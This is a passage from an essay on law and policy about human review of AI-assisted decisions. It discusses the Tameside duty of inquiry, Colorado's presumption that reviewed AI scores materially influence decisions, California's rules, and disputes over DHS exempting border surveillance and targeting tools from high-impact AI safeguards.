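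Huq looks for a remedy in an older rule that applies to public authorities whether or not they use AI. In *Tameside*, a case from the 1970s, a newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools instead of replacing them with comprehensives. The education secretary thought the council could not select pupils in time because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, so he ordered it to go ahead with the original plan. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers' help, so he had not informed himself adequately.

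Huq argues that when an AI materially influences an official's decision, reasonable inquiry should cover whether the AI is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. How much an authority must find out would depend on the law it is applying and how heavily it relies on the system. An official who follows a risk score without any idea how often it is wrong, or whether anyone tested it on similar people, could then have acted unlawfully even though a person made the decision.

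The *Tameside* duty is weaker than this may suggest. Authorities choose what to investigate and how far to go, and a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. It won't intervene just because another inquiry would have been sensible. Huq notes that Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, doubts whether this standard is strict enough when an AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks the standard can work as it stands, because once an authority relies substantially on an AI, information about the AI's reliability becomes central to a rational decision. Judges may not accept this argument about how they should apply the duty. A lenient court might also be satisfied with the supplier's test results, even if they came from a different population.

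The argument would still give authorities a reason to record what their officials knew about a system. *AI in local decision-making*, by the British law firm Browne Jacobson, warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain where its key inputs came from or how good they were. A log's input and version fields would provide part of that explanation, but not the system's error rate.

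Britain's Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults, is a possible test case. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that its caseworkers now receive an AI-written summary with each referral, about 1,200 a month. The service has not published how often the summaries are right, though it may have measured this privately, and caseworkers can presumably still read the evidence. But if a summary left out a fact in someone's favour, a caseworker who relied on it could make an omission error without disagreeing with any recommendation. On Huq's argument, a court could ask what the service knew about such omissions before it adopted the tool.

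### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has shifted responsibility for proving human judgement to the organisation that uses the system. *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies if an automated output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. An employer could easily say that a recruiter made up their own mind and that the automated score made no difference.

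The state's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that make this harder to say. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted text. If a system produces a score, rank or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, Colorado presumes that it materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided:

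- independently reviewed substantial information other than the output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority and expertise to conduct their own review.

In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. Colorado still presumes that the scores mattered, because the manager saw them, but the manager can probably rebut this presumption with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

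These conditions are close to what an operator needs to challenge a system. They also match several fields of the log described above, so an employer now has a practical reason to record what recruiters read and how long they took. A log that includes the recruiter's first judgement could be especially useful, because the presumption applies to outputs that someone reviews before or during the decision. An employer who could show that a recruiter decided before seeing the score might avoid the presumption altogether. An earlier draft, in the Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), also covered whether the decision-maker saw the output before deciding, and whether they saw the primary evidence or only the output.

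The list also includes a decision by the employer that was inconsistent with the output, but this evidence is less helpful. If decisions about other candidates count, the two offices above could each cite 30, although nearly all of the second office's overrides were mistakes. Employers might even reject an occasional recommendation to build a record of independence.

The presumption affects only whether the law covers the system, not whether the employer discriminated or made the wrong decision. If the law applies, the employer must tell a rejected candidate within 30 days what role the system played. Staney reports that the candidate can then ask for a human review, which the employer must finish within 45 days and without help from AI. Under the statute, the reviewer must consider the available primary evidence, have the training and authority to change the decision, and have enough information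 about the system's limitations and main factors. The reviewer must also not "default to the system output".

That last condition is difficult to test, because a reviewer who confirms the original rejection may have deferred to the score or reached the same conclusion from the evidence. The law requires organisations to keep records for three years, but its examples are version numbers, lists of software changes and documents about fixes. It does not specifically mention the reviewer's reasoning. *Making review rights usable*, Contestability's comment to the attorney general, asked for records of what reviewers had considered.

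Other parts of the law limit what an affected person can do. Candidates can correct false personal data but not a score or prediction, and employers must offer a human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law also exempts some fraud-prevention technology, so the benefits claimant with someone else's debt might have no rights under it.

Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption in the October draft was broader than the statute. He asked for at least 12 months to comply and said the state had not estimated the cost. The cost could be high if recruiters have to document their reasoning about thousands of applicants, and some employers may respond with uninformative standard phrases. An employer could reduce the work by logging the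 data, version and time automatically and asking for written reasons only where they matter most, such as when a recruiter abandons a first judgement after seeing the score.

The rules' practical effect is still uncertain. Staney says they are adopted but not yet final, and a court has paused enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and organisations get 60 days to fix a violation.

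California's rules, which also start on 1 January 2027, give employers a different incentive. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the rules apply only when a system substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer avoids them if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's conditions are similar, but Colorado assumes that a score the recruiter saw had an effect. A recruiter who reads the file and then lets a score settle a close case could therefore fall outside California's rules but within Colorado's.

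### Homeland Security and human review

US government rules for AI have a similar exception, and critics accuse the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) of exploiting it. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI, including impact assessments, staff training and a chance for affected people to appeal. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, reports that DHS exempted several immigration enforcement tools that the policy presumed to be high-impact, because its staff did not rely fully on the tools' outputs.

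Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, argues that people can't review an output independently because they can't forget it once they have seen it. That is too strong as a general claim, since child-welfare workers and judges have often departed from the scores they saw. But she doesn't need to show that people always follow an output, because under the policy an output can be "a principal basis" even if an agent also considers other things.

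One disputed system is a set of surveillance towers on the border that detect moving objects, classify them as people, vehicles or animals, and alert agents. DHS says it exempted them because the AI only notifies agents that something it can recognise is in view. An agent who looks at the image can probably see whether it shows a person or a cow, so human review should catch many false alarms. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

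The disagreement is partly about which decision counts. The alert may be the main reason for sending agents to a place, but whether they arrest someone also depends on what they learn when they arrive. The AI therefore seems to play a small part if DHS looks only at the arrest, but it plays a large part if sending armed agents to meet someone is itself a decision that significantly affects that person.

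DHS's argument would be weaker for tools whose outputs are harder to check. Froude also criticises the department's use of one such tool, ELITE, an app that maps potential deportation targets in an area. An agent can't tell from a point on a map whether the underlying address or immigration record is correct. To check, the agent would need the source of the data and time to look at the original record before going to the address.

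DHS could support its position with logs of how often agents reject alerts and leads, what other evidence they consult, and how often they seek the wrong person. It could also plant outdated addresses among the leads and count how many of them agents catch before leaving the office.
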